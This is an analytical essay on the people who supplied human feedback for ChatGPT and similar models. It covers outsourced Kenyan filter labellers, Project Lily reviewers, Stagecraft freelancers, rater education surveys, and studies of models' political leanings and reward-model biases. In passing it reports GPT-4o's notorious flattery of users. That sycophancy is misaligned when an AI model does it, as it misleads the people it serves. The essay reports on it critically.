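Semafor's account differs most from the Times's on the programmers' education. Semafor reports that the contractors whom OpenAI and other companies hire around the world are "typically not computer science graduates" and lack advanced coding knowledge. This is a generalisation about several companies, and someone without a computer science degree may well have one in economics or physics. Still, it suggests that OpenAI was paying for competent, ordinary programming at the time and was not hiring only specialists.

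### Sama's workers and the safety filter

In the TIME magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) describes a group that did a different kind of work. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers read the passages in three teams, one for sexual abuse, one for hate speech and one for violence. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that its rate covered all its costs, including team leaders and infrastructure, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

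Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the figure at 70. All four employees he interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the arrangement eight months early and delivered its last batch in March 2022, well before ChatGPT's launch.

These labels were used to train a detector, a separate program that learns from examples to recognise harmful text. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company eventually built the detector into ChatGPT, where it could check the chatbot's output before a user saw it. Training the detector required labels showing whether a passage belonged to a forbidden category, regardless of whether it was clear, polite or well argued. A reward model is instead trained on people's preferences between two answers. Sama's workers could therefore affect what ChatGPT was blocked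 from showing, but they did not teach it which of two acceptable answers was better. They also did not write answers for it to imitate, so ChatGPT could not have picked up their English from this project.

The detector may also have influenced the training of later models, because OpenAI said the work helped it remove toxic text from training data. Labelling for a filter still calls for judgement. One worker had to label a story in which a character is raped but later appears to reciprocate, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

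OpenAI valued the contracts for the Kenyan workers' labelling at about $150,000 in total, which would pay for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. The whole dataset for WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model, took roughly 5,100 hours by the estimate given earlier. The Kenyan workers would therefore account for a considerable share of all the human labelling behind ChatGPT, although they did not judge chat answers.

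### Testing "mainly", "highly educated" and "employees"

The groups in the table may overlap, so their numbers cannot be added up. For example, one of the labellers in Semafor's report could also be among the hundreds the Times reported.

| Group | Task | Terms and pay | Education | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers in the launch post | Wrote both sides of conversations and ranked answers | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's own account |
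| Hundreds of workers in the New York Times | Helped to teach the chatbot | Hired for this work | Described as well educated | A newspaper's description |
| American contractors in the NBC report | Data labelling to improve ChatGPT | Contractors, about $15 an hour | No figures for the group | Interviews with two contractors |
| About 600 remote labellers | Data labelling of an unspecified kind | Contractors, pay not given | Not given | Unnamed people familiar with the hiring |
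| About 400 remote programmers | Code with written explanations | Contractors, pay not given | Typically no computer science degree | The same people, and one applicant |
| About three dozen workers in Kenya | Labelled harmful text for a filter | Employees of Sama, $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Not given | Contracts, payslips and four workers |

The idea that the trainers were OpenAI employees has the least support. Altman put OpenAI's headcount at 375 in early 2023, and Semafor notes that he did not appear to include contractors. If so, the contractors OpenAI had taken on in the previous six months alone outnumbered its staff by more than two and a half to one. NBC and Semafor describe contractors, and the Kenyan workers were employed by another company. Some of OpenAI's staff may also have been trainers, which would fit the wording of the launch post. But none of these reports suggests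 that employees produced most of the conversations or rankings, and 375 people who were also building the models would have struggled to find the time.

The evidence for "highly educated" is better, though it is thin. Besides the Times's description, there is the survey of InstructGPT's raters, in which 17 of 19 respondents had a degree, and OpenAI reused that team's data. The work itself also favoured people who could write clear English prose. On the other side are the programmers without computer science degrees and the labellers about whose schooling nobody has published anything. It seems likely that most of the people who wrote and ranked ChatGPT's answers had been to university. If "highly educated" means a master's degree or a doctorate, there is not enough evidence to say so of the 2022 team. (OpenAI and its competitors recruited specialists with such degrees in larger numbers later.)

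No public source gives the share of ChatGPT's feedback that came from any of these groups, so outsiders can't check whether it came "mainly" from one of them. A complete list of trainers and their degrees wouldn't show this either, because a few people may have done much of the work, as the five busiest contractors did for WebGPT. OpenAI could check using its payment records.

The evidence thus best fits a weaker version of the claim. Contractors, many of them probably graduates, did most of the rating that reporters have traced, and employees decided whom to hire and what to ask for.

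### Altman on choosing raters

In a 2023 interview days after the release of GPT-4, ChatGPT's next model, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman whether a company's employees could affect the bias of its system. Altman agreed completely (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He said OpenAI tried to avoid San Francisco's groupthink, and found the AI field's groupthink harder to escape. He thought his company did better at this than others in the city but was probably still "pretty deeply in it".

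Fridman then asked whether the model's bias could be separated from the employees'. Altman replied that he worried most about the bias of "the human feedback raters", and that choosing them was the part of the process OpenAI understood least. The company was still working out how to select people, verify that they were a representative sample, and use different raters for different places, and it had not yet built the means to do so. He said this about four months after the launch, so OpenAI cannot have verified that the people who trained the first ChatGPT were a representative sample.

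Altman then joked that nobody would want all the labels to come from students at elite American universities, and apologised for the dig. He did not say that OpenAI's raters were such students. Fridman called a rater's social category a "shallow heuristic", because people from a group known for certain beliefs may be open-minded. He would choose raters for how well they did the task, how well they empathised with other people's experience, and whether they could work out how groups with a different worldview would answer. Altman agreed that empathy mattered a great deal. He said he often asked people in interviews to make the best case for the beliefs of someone they really disagreed with, and many could not even pretend to be willing.

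Fridman's approach has some merit, because a thoughtful graduate may predict what a farmer wants from an answer better than a careless farmer would. But empathy depends on knowing what to imagine. In the example of the college assistant, a well-meaning rater from a rich family might not think of the Pell Grant, having never needed one. Somebody also has to judge which candidates are good at understanding others, and if OpenAI's staff do this, the hiring test could bring back the groupthink Altman hoped to escape. The only way to find out whether raters understand a group's preferences is to compare their ratings with those of the group's members.

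Altman also said that feedback training worked with "remarkably little data". This makes the choice of raters more important, because each person's judgements are a larger part of a small dataset. He was not proud of ChatGPT's bias at launch, though he thought GPT-4 had improved on it a great deal. He thought no single version would ever seem unbiased to everyone, so he favoured a fairly neutral default that users could adjust, for example through the system message, a standing instruction on how the model should behave. This would reduce the raters' influence only for users who change the default, which the raters helped to set.

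### Karpathy's average data labeller

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2024 that language models learn basically by imitating data from human labelers. He was responding to someone's suggestion to ask an AI how to run the government, and said people should think of asking an AI as "asking the average data labeler" on the internet. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the post on his blog.

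The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* sets out his reasoning. When a user asks for the top ten sights in Amsterdam, the model gives the sort of list that labellers gave when they had similar questions. If no labeller ever answered that question, it produces something statistically similar to the answers it did see. For advice on government, Karpathy said, one might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 for half an hour's research, on condition that she follow the company's 100 pages of labelling instructions. (This works out at $20 an hour, not far above the rate NBC reported.)

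Karpathy qualified this himself, saying that companies hire experts for specialised subjects. Physicians write the answers to medical questions, and mathematicians as eminent as Terence Tao help with mathematics. The model needs only enough examples to learn how an expert responds, not an expert's answer to every possible question. It may still imitate the expert's manner without having the knowledge or reasoning behind the answer. Even so, The Decoder reports, Karpathy thinks its answers are usually better than the average internet user's. He was describing the industry in general, so his remarks about physicians and mathematicians aren't evidence about the 2022 team.

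The comparison helps correct the idea that a chatbot is an oracle, but it overstates how much of an answer comes from the labeller. A model learns a great deal from pretraining that Mary doesn't know, such as how to translate her report into Portuguese and then Polish, or the plots of a thousand novels. OpenAI had described a problem with this difference in knowledge in its 2022 launch post. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a demonstration reflects what the labeller knows. If a labeller confidently names a battle that the model has never learned about, the model may learn to name battles confidently even when it doesn't know the answer.

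The model is trained on labellers' rankings of answers as well as by imitation. Labellers can recognise a better explanation than they could have written, so the model can end up writing better than any of them. Their judgement still limits it, because they cannot reward a quality they fail to notice.

"Average" is misleading too. As in the worked example of the two rater pools, a model trained on a three-to-one majority may give the majority's answer nine times out of ten, which is closer to a winner-takes-all vote than to an average. The busiest labellers also have more influence than the rest.

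The labellers also have 100 pages of instructions to follow. Karpathy says models call something "a debated question" because companies tell labellers to use such language to stay neutral. If Mary is following that rule, her answer about how to run a government reveals little of what she thinks. On controversial subjects, where her opinions would otherwise matter most, the model's answers may mainly reflect the choices of the employees who wrote the rules.

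## Specialist contractors since 2024, and companies that used employees

Karpathy said that companies hire physicians and mathematicians, and the practice has since spread through the industry. OpenAI still relies on contractors to rate ChatGPT, but it now has thousands of them, and data vendors recruit many for their knowledge of a profession. Outsiders know about them mostly from leaked documents, job advertisements and contractors who spoke to reporters.

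### Project Lily

The best account of the people who rate ChatGPT's everyday answers is Cox's (2026) *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors, known as prompt reviewers, to read real conversations between users and the chatbot. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, reviewers get the conversation and an overview of the user's earlier chats, summarise what the user was trying to accomplish, criticise several versions of the reply, and score them from one to seven.

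InstructGPT's raters did not know why a customer wanted an answer. Lily's reviewers have more information, but they still have to guess. If someone complains to ChatGPT about a landlord, one reviewer may summarise this as a request for legal advice and another as a wish for sympathy, and they will then prefer different replies. A reviewer's background could therefore affect how they interpret a request before they score any replies.

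Scores also hold more information than a ranking. If four replies get 7, 5, 5 and 2, the scores yield five usable pairs and one tie, and show that the last reply was rated much lower than the others. But a generous reviewer may give a 5 where a strict one would give a 3, so the developer can safely compare scores only from the same person, unless it corrects for such habits. It is unclear whether OpenAI trains on the size of the gaps or just on the order.

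Under detailed style rules, reviewers are supposed to steer ChatGPT away from flattery (for which OpenAI's GPT-4o model had become notorious), emojis and "AI-speak", and towards restrained, professional language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives examples of a rule against human-like claims: ChatGPT may tell a user that it found some information, but may not claim to know what an experience is like or speak "as a chef".

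These rules could make ChatGPT more reserved whatever the reviewers' temperament, since even a reviewer who likes emojis has to mark them down. But one contractor complained that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other. When rules conflict, reviewers have more room to follow their own taste.

Reviewers on the Lily project make little use of specialist knowledge. According to Tom's Hardware, they flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, which suggests that at least one other team grades it.

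Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the reviewers, and Mercor, a data vendor, handles their pay. One reviewer in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour, over three times the rate NBC reported in 2023, for work the reviewer called "very rote". The pay and the tasks don't show how much schooling the reviewers have had.

The choice of conversations is another possible source of bias. The setting that makes chats eligible for review is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and off for business and education accounts. Reviewers therefore probably see more of what people ask at home than of what they ask through an employer's account. They also see less from people who care enough about privacy to change the setting. Before review, a filter removes names, addresses and other identifying details, though OpenAI says it can miss some.

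Cox relied on internal documents, real prompts and conversations with one person who works on them. The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI's reviewers were told to do, but weaker evidence of what they did. OpenAI has not disputed that people read chats, and after the story appeared it pointed to a page on its website where it says humans may review content to improve the models. *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary in The Insider, notes that the material doesn't identify which model was being trained. The number of scores isn't public either, so nobody outside the company can work out Lily's share of ChatGPT's feedback.

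Other developers also use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people review conversations with its chatbot Claude if the user has opted in. Mynavi News' *Copilotのプロンプトや画像、人間の委託作業員がレビュー* (2026) summarises a later 404 Media report on contractors who rate image edits by Microsoft's Copilot. They check whether the edit follows the user's request, keeps the rest of the picture intact and avoids unnatural distortions, which probably requires good eyesight and patience more than a degree.

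### Project Stagecraft

Other contractors write training material for ChatGPT instead of judging its replies. In April 2026 Business Insider reported on Project Stagecraft, which the data vendor Handshake AI runs for OpenAI. According to the part of that report reprinted in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, the project uses about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers and pays them $50 an hour or more. The Technology Express' *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Training Across 400+ Jobs to Build Expert-Level AI* counts more than 400 occupations in the project, including commercial pilots, pharmacists, soil scientists and agricultural managers.

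Contractors draw on their own careers to invent a "job persona" and write a prompt as if they were asking a colleague to do real work. According to Digital Today, they must specify the persona's situation and goals, the reference material, and what the colleague should deliver. Handshake checks each submission twice and OpenAI checks it a third time, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). If OpenAI's employees do the third check, they make the final decision about which tasks are realistic in jobs most of them have never done.

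OpenAI and Handshake have also asked contractors for actual files from past or current jobs, along with the instructions that led to them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which retells a Wired report. OpenAI supplied a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for removing confidential details. A real budget or slide deck reflects what a manager accepted as finished, so it may teach a model a workplace's customs as much as the uploader's taste.

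Stagecraft covers a narrower range of people than a list of 400 occupations suggests. Handshake's training guide focuses the project on "knowledge work, not manual labor", so a farm manager's planning would belong in it but milking the cows would not. This favours jobs that graduates tend to hold, though it doesn't exclude everyone else. In one advertisement, Handshake offers commercial pilots $75 an hour for temporary work and asks for no experience with AI. In another, it tells pilots to upload a résumé and verify their identity before it matches them to projects for "leading AI labs", so they might work on Stagecraft or for one of OpenAI's competitors.

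The guide also lists evaluating the model's abilities as one purpose of the data. If OpenAI used a task only as a test, the results would affect what the company tries to improve, but ChatGPT would not learn from the task directly. The published accounts describe Stagecraft as training, and OpenAI may well use the material for both training and testing.

### What a grading rubric adds to a ranking

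Many specialists now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to one task. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya, who found this work through Mercor after AI had taken over much of her content marketing job. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Her managers called the company behind the project only "the client". Mercor had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether her rubrics were used for ChatGPT.

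The feature links this work to the lack of automatic checks outside fields such as coding. No program can test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid professionals to list what a good one contains. An AI grader can then score new answers against the list.

Suppose an accountant writes a rubric for a note explaining why a company's quarterly profit fell:

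| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main cause and gives the figure | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Separates one-off costs from lasting ones | 3 | Yes | No |
| Points out missing data | 2 | Yes | No |
| Fits on one page | 1 | No | Yes |
| Score | 11 | 10 (91%) | 6 (55%) |

Someone ranking the two answers in a hurry might well choose B because it is short and pleasant to read, but the rubric gives A the higher score. If the accountant had awarded eight points for fitting on one page, B would have won by 13 points to 10. The accountant's priorities still determine which answer scores higher, but they are now written in the rubric, where a reviewer can read them and object.

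A ranking covers only the answers the rater saw, but an AI grader can apply a rubric to any number of new answers to the same task, so a few hours of one specialist's work may influence thousands of judgements. The specialist's background also affects a rubric differently, because a ranking can reflect preferences that raters don't notice in themselves, such as a liking for long answers, while a rubric contains only what its author thought to write down. Anything the specialist forgot earns no points, even if it would be useful to the reader. The AI grader also interprets vague criteria such as "clear" or "professional" in its own way.

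### How educated the contractors are

The largest recent survey of such workers supports the idea that raters are highly educated, at least in the United States. It appears in *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the consultancy Oxford Economics wrote with Scale AI's funding. In October 2025 Oxford Economics emailed a random sample of American contractors on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for this work, and analysed 914 replies. Of these respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% of the American workforce, and over 40% had a master's, professional or doctoral degree, compared with 17%. The table compares their answers with those of InstructGPT's 19 respondents.

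| Highest level of education | Outlier, United States, 2025 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 7% | 10.5% |
| Associate's degree or vocational training | 9% | Not reported |
| Bachelor's or undergraduate degree | 44% | 52.6% |
| Master's or professional degree | 32% | 36.8% |
| Doctorate | 9% | 0% |

The groups have similar shares of graduates and differ mainly in the share with doctorates. Even that difference may be due to chance, because a random sample of 19 people from the Outlier group would include nobody with a doctorate about one time in six.

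The survey does not sample OpenAI's raters. It was carried out after Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025, and Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that several long-standing customers, including rivals of Meta, stopped doing business with Scale AI after the deal. The survey covers only people in the United States who chose to reply, and Scale AI has an interest in presenting its workforce as skilled and content. But the addresses were selected at random, which is a strength, and the true share of graduates could be below half, rather than 84%, only if graduates were much more likely to reply than everyone else.

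As on WebGPT, some people did much more of the work than others. About 23% of the respondents spent 30 or more hours a week on annotation. If those in the top group worked 45 hours and everyone else worked the midpoint of the range they ticked, the 23% did about 45% of all the hours. The published tables don't break down education by hours worked.

Many of these contractors were apparently graduates doing general work under someone else's rules, as Lily's reviewers may be. Asked where they contributed most, 21% of respondents chose language, 18% creative writing and 13% general projects, compared with 6% for biology and 5% for mathematics. Only 39% thought subject expertise was among the most important skills for the work, while 88% named the ability to follow complex guidelines.

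*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the labour advocacy group TechEquity, describes a poorer and less settled workforce. Its 160 American respondents earned a median of $15 an hour in 2025, and 87% were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The two groups found them through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Most respondents were on a vendor's payroll, and many worked on Google's products. These results are no better a guide to OpenAI's raters than Scale AI's results are, but they make it hard to treat well-paid specialists as typical of the industry.

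The pay that vendors advertise varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a condensed matter physicist. It adds that experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. A survey limited to the United States misses the lower-paid raters, who may also be graduates.

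Companies recruit some raters through universities. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes a recent graduate of Northwestern University's journalism school whom an Outlier recruiter contacted through the university's Handshake portal. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, after an AI avatar interviews them and analyses their speech. Applicants with doctorates complain online that they can see no pattern in who gets hired. The low acceptance rate shows that many people apply, but not whether the interview picks the best raters.

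### AI-written work and careless ratings

A lawyer whom a vendor hires for her judgement may use a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. All three said that contractors who review other people's work must not use AI, and two knew of people who had lost their jobs over it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

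If a physician pastes in an answer from a chatbot, her training has no influence on the wording, and the model learns to imitate another model, though her degree would still count in any survey of the workforce. Cox's sources gave no reliable estimate of how often workers pasted in chatbot answers. One said there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands, which might mean 2% or 20%.

Catching contractors who use AI is difficult. The instructions forbid reviewers to use Grammarly or AI-detection programs, which OpenAI's vendors consider unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work that arrives too quickly, and judge the overall pattern. This puts careful writers with a formal style at some risk of false accusation, and could teach contractors to write less formally. The method also works much better on written answers than on scores, because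 a score of five looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. Cox does not link this behavior to work for OpenAI.

For common kinds of question, the arithmetic largely supports that view. In the earlier example, 75% of raters prefer answer A, and the model ends up giving A 90% of the time. If a tenth of the judgements become random, the preference for A falls to 72.5% and the model gives A 87% of the time. If that tenth are always the opposite of what the rater prefers, the figures are 70% and 84%. But the effect is this small only when there are many judgements about the same kind of answer. If only one cardiologist rates a difficult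 heart case and she clicks at random, no other ratings offset hers, so carelessness may do the most damage where companies pay the most for expertise.

Honest specialists can also run short of time. A communications expert told Bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for work that ran over, and tripled the number of people on the project. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with a time target felt it was often too short for accurate work. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined. Mercor then offered her work assessing conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Her years as a writer presumably helped her judge tone at first, but probably helped less by the end of the night.

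### Employees at Databricks and xAI

American courts may still decide that some contractors are legally employees. In Texas, a lawsuit alleges that Mercor misclassifies lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors, and that it sets their rates, controls their hours and monitors their screens. In California, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but denied breaking the law. The judge had not ruled on final approval as of 17 November 2026, according to Infobae. Even if the Texas workers won, they would be employees of Mercor, not of the company whose model they trained. Similarly, the Kenyan workers who labelled text for ChatGPT's safety filter were employed by Sama rather than OpenAI. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama is now liquidating.

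Two other AI developers used their own staff. Databricks, which sells software for managing data, released a model called Dolly 2.0 in April 2023. It had trained the first Dolly on answers from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms restricted the use of such answers to build competing products. To get data without this restriction, Databricks held a contest among its employees, with prizes for the top 20 contributors. It says more than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 pairs of prompts and answers. That is slightly more than the 12,725 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised training, and over a hundred times as many people contributed.

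Databricks told its staff not to use generative AI or copy from any website except Wikipedia. It warns in the dataset's description that the material may reflect the interests and word choices of its employees, who do not represent the world's population. The idea of a chatbot that learned from a technology company's staff therefore fits Dolly much better than ChatGPT. The employees influenced Dolly only through demonstrations, because Databricks did not train a reward model on comparisons. They wrote an average of three answers each, which left little room for any one person's style, although the prizes may have led a few to write far more.

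Elon Musk's company xAI employed its raters as "AI tutors" for its chatbot Grok. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 of them, about a third of its annotation team. The company was cutting back on generalists and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. It promised to pay the laid-off tutors until their contracts ended or until 30 November, but cut off their access to its systems immediately.

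Earlier that year, Business Insider had described training documents in which xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Tutors were supposed to rate by those instructions even if they disagreed with Musk's politics, just as Lily's contractors must mark down an emoji even if they like it. Employing the tutors gave xAI direct control over their training and supervision, but it did not leave them free to pass on their own values.

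Neither company's example isolates the effect of using employees instead of contractors. Dolly differed from InstructGPT in its base model and training method as well as in who wrote the answers, and xAI's tutors worked under rules that OpenAI's contractors did not have. To measure that effect alone, a developer would have to give employees and contractors with similar education the same prompts and instructions, then train a separate copy of the same model on each group's judgements.

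## Values: whose survey answers the models give

Outsiders cannot run that comparison on ChatGPT, so many researchers study finished models instead. They give a model questions from opinion polls and find the people whose answers are most similar. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test of this kind, and later researchers often cite it for the finding that chatbots resemble educated liberals.

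### Pew's questions and the similarity score

The test uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects from guns and abortion to driverless cars and whether people trust their spouse with money. Pew polled thousands of Americans each time and recorded their schooling, income, religion and politics, so the researchers could work out how 60 groups had answered.

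They then gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and a smaller developer, AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the developers had tuned the other five on human demonstrations or feedback. The nine did not include ChatGPT, and the most closely related model tested was OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would continue with the letter A, B, C and so on. They set aside the option of refusing and scaled the rest to add up to 100%. The result is a spread of answers that they could compare with a group's spread, using this score:

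similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where moving everybody by one option counts as 1. Suppose that 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", while the model's shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The running totals over the first three options are 40, 70 and 90 for the people and 10, 30 and 60 for the model. The gaps between them are 30, 40 and 30 points, which add up to 100, so W is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

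The score penalises certainty as well as disagreement. A model that always chose these people's most common answer would score 0.67, the same as the model that reverses their opinions. A model that gave every option 25% would score higher, at 0.83, without favouring any answer.

### Before and after human feedback

No model's answers matched the American public's well. Each of the 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the public as a whole than any model did. Most models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other. The table gives scores for davinci, one of OpenAI's base models, and three tuned models from the same period.

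| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
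| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.694 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.714 | 0.770 | 0.716 |

The base model's survey answers are closest to those of people with little schooling and low incomes, while text-davinci-003's are closer to those of postgraduates, high earners, liberals and agnostics. The pattern varies by subject. On religion, the answers of both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are closest to those of conservatives.

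The differences are small. Moving about a tenth of respondents one option along on a four-option question would produce the 0.032 gap between postgraduates and people who did not finish high school. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, also matches every group less closely than davinci does. The score for postgraduates fell from 0.775 to 0.716, and the drop was larger for conservatives (0.090) than for liberals (0.053).

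Much of that fall comes from the model's certainty. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared its answers with each group's most popular answers, and on contentious topics they matched those of liberals and moderates. Reinforcement learning with a low penalty weight would produce this kind of certainty.

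Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of tuning, because text-davinci-003 descends from a different model. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, then improved it to make text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues did not test code-davinci-002, so the lean towards graduates could have been present before any rater worked on the model.

Two other pairs on their list are better matched. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-001, which is the same size as davinci, on human demonstrations, and AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta is a tuned version of its j1-grande. In these pairs, tuning reduced the lean towards the least educated but did not reverse it. The gap between the least educated and postgraduates shrank from 0.026 to 0.002 in OpenAI's pair and from 0.039 to 0.023 in AI21's. Of the five tuned models, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to postgraduates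 than to people who had not finished high school, so human feedback in general did not cause the reversal.

### From resemblance to cause

Santurkar and colleagues remark that the groups whose views are closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resemble InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They add in a footnote that nobody can infer from this who rated the commercial models' answers, because the data and workers behind those models are not public. That caution deserves more emphasis, since the inference from "the model resembles educated liberals" to "educated raters made it liberal" has several weak points.

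Pew surveyed people in the United States, but only three of the 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey were American. OpenAI published nothing about the raters' politics. A graduate in Manila or Dhaka may well disagree with a graduate in Boston about religion or the family, so similar education is a poor reason to expect them to answer Pew's questions the same way.

If raters leave their own traits in a model, tuning should have brought it closer to young people, because most of the surveyed raters were under 35. Davinci scored 0.795 with Americans aged 18 to 29 and 0.770 with those over 65. Text-davinci-003, the tuned model, scored 0.700 and 0.698, so the lean towards the young almost vanished. This is a rough check because the two models differ in more than their raters, but the comparison by education has the same weakness.

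The lean towards graduates may also result from the political lean. American graduates are more liberal than other Americans on many questions, so a model that gives liberal answers will resemble graduates even if education itself has no effect. Santurkar and colleagues scored groups by one trait at a time, so their results can't separate the two. That would require comparing how closely the models match, say, liberals who left school early and conservatives who have doctorates.

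The raters may still have favoured liberal answers, perhaps partly because of their education. But rating instructions, web text and training for truthfulness could each make a model lean the same way.

### Instructions that lean without mentioning politics

OpenAI told its raters to favor harmless answers, and its hiring test measured whether candidates agreed with its researchers about offensive text. If a rater marks down an answer for insulting immigrants, the model may learn to choose the option friendlier to immigrants in a Pew question on immigration, even though the instructions contained no position on border policy and the rater expressed none. A conservative rater who followed the instructions would have the same effect.

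xAI, which makes Grok, told its tutors to look out for "woke ideology". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which audits two encyclopedias for political neutrality, reports that some evaluations place Grok among the left-leaning majority of leading models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. If xAI's instructions moved Grok to the right, the shift was too small to show up in every test. A cleaner experiment would have the same raters judge the same answers under two sets of rules, and then train a model on each set of judgements.

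### Values that come from the web text

Tuned models' liberal opinions could still come partly from the web text, even though base models did not come out as liberal. A base model can write in many voices, and tuning narrows them to that of a polite, well-informed assistant. If people who write in that voice on the web tend to be liberal, the model could pick up some of their opinions along with their manner, without any rater rewarding a liberal opinion. This is a conjecture, though two studies of open models make it more plausible.

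One is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which classifies samples of the text behind OLMo 2, a model with public training data:

| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Later pretraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference training | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

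At least 93% of the documents at every training stage were politically neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents always outnumbered right-leaning ones, especially in fine-tuning. The web text and the later training data may therefore push a model in the same direction, which makes it harder to tell which of them explains its political leaning. The mix in OpenAI's training data could be quite different.

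The more direct evidence comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model starts as a language model, and they studied how much of the original remains in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, both families of open models. They used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. One developer had used the same preference data to train two of the reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama one to variations of "Freedom".

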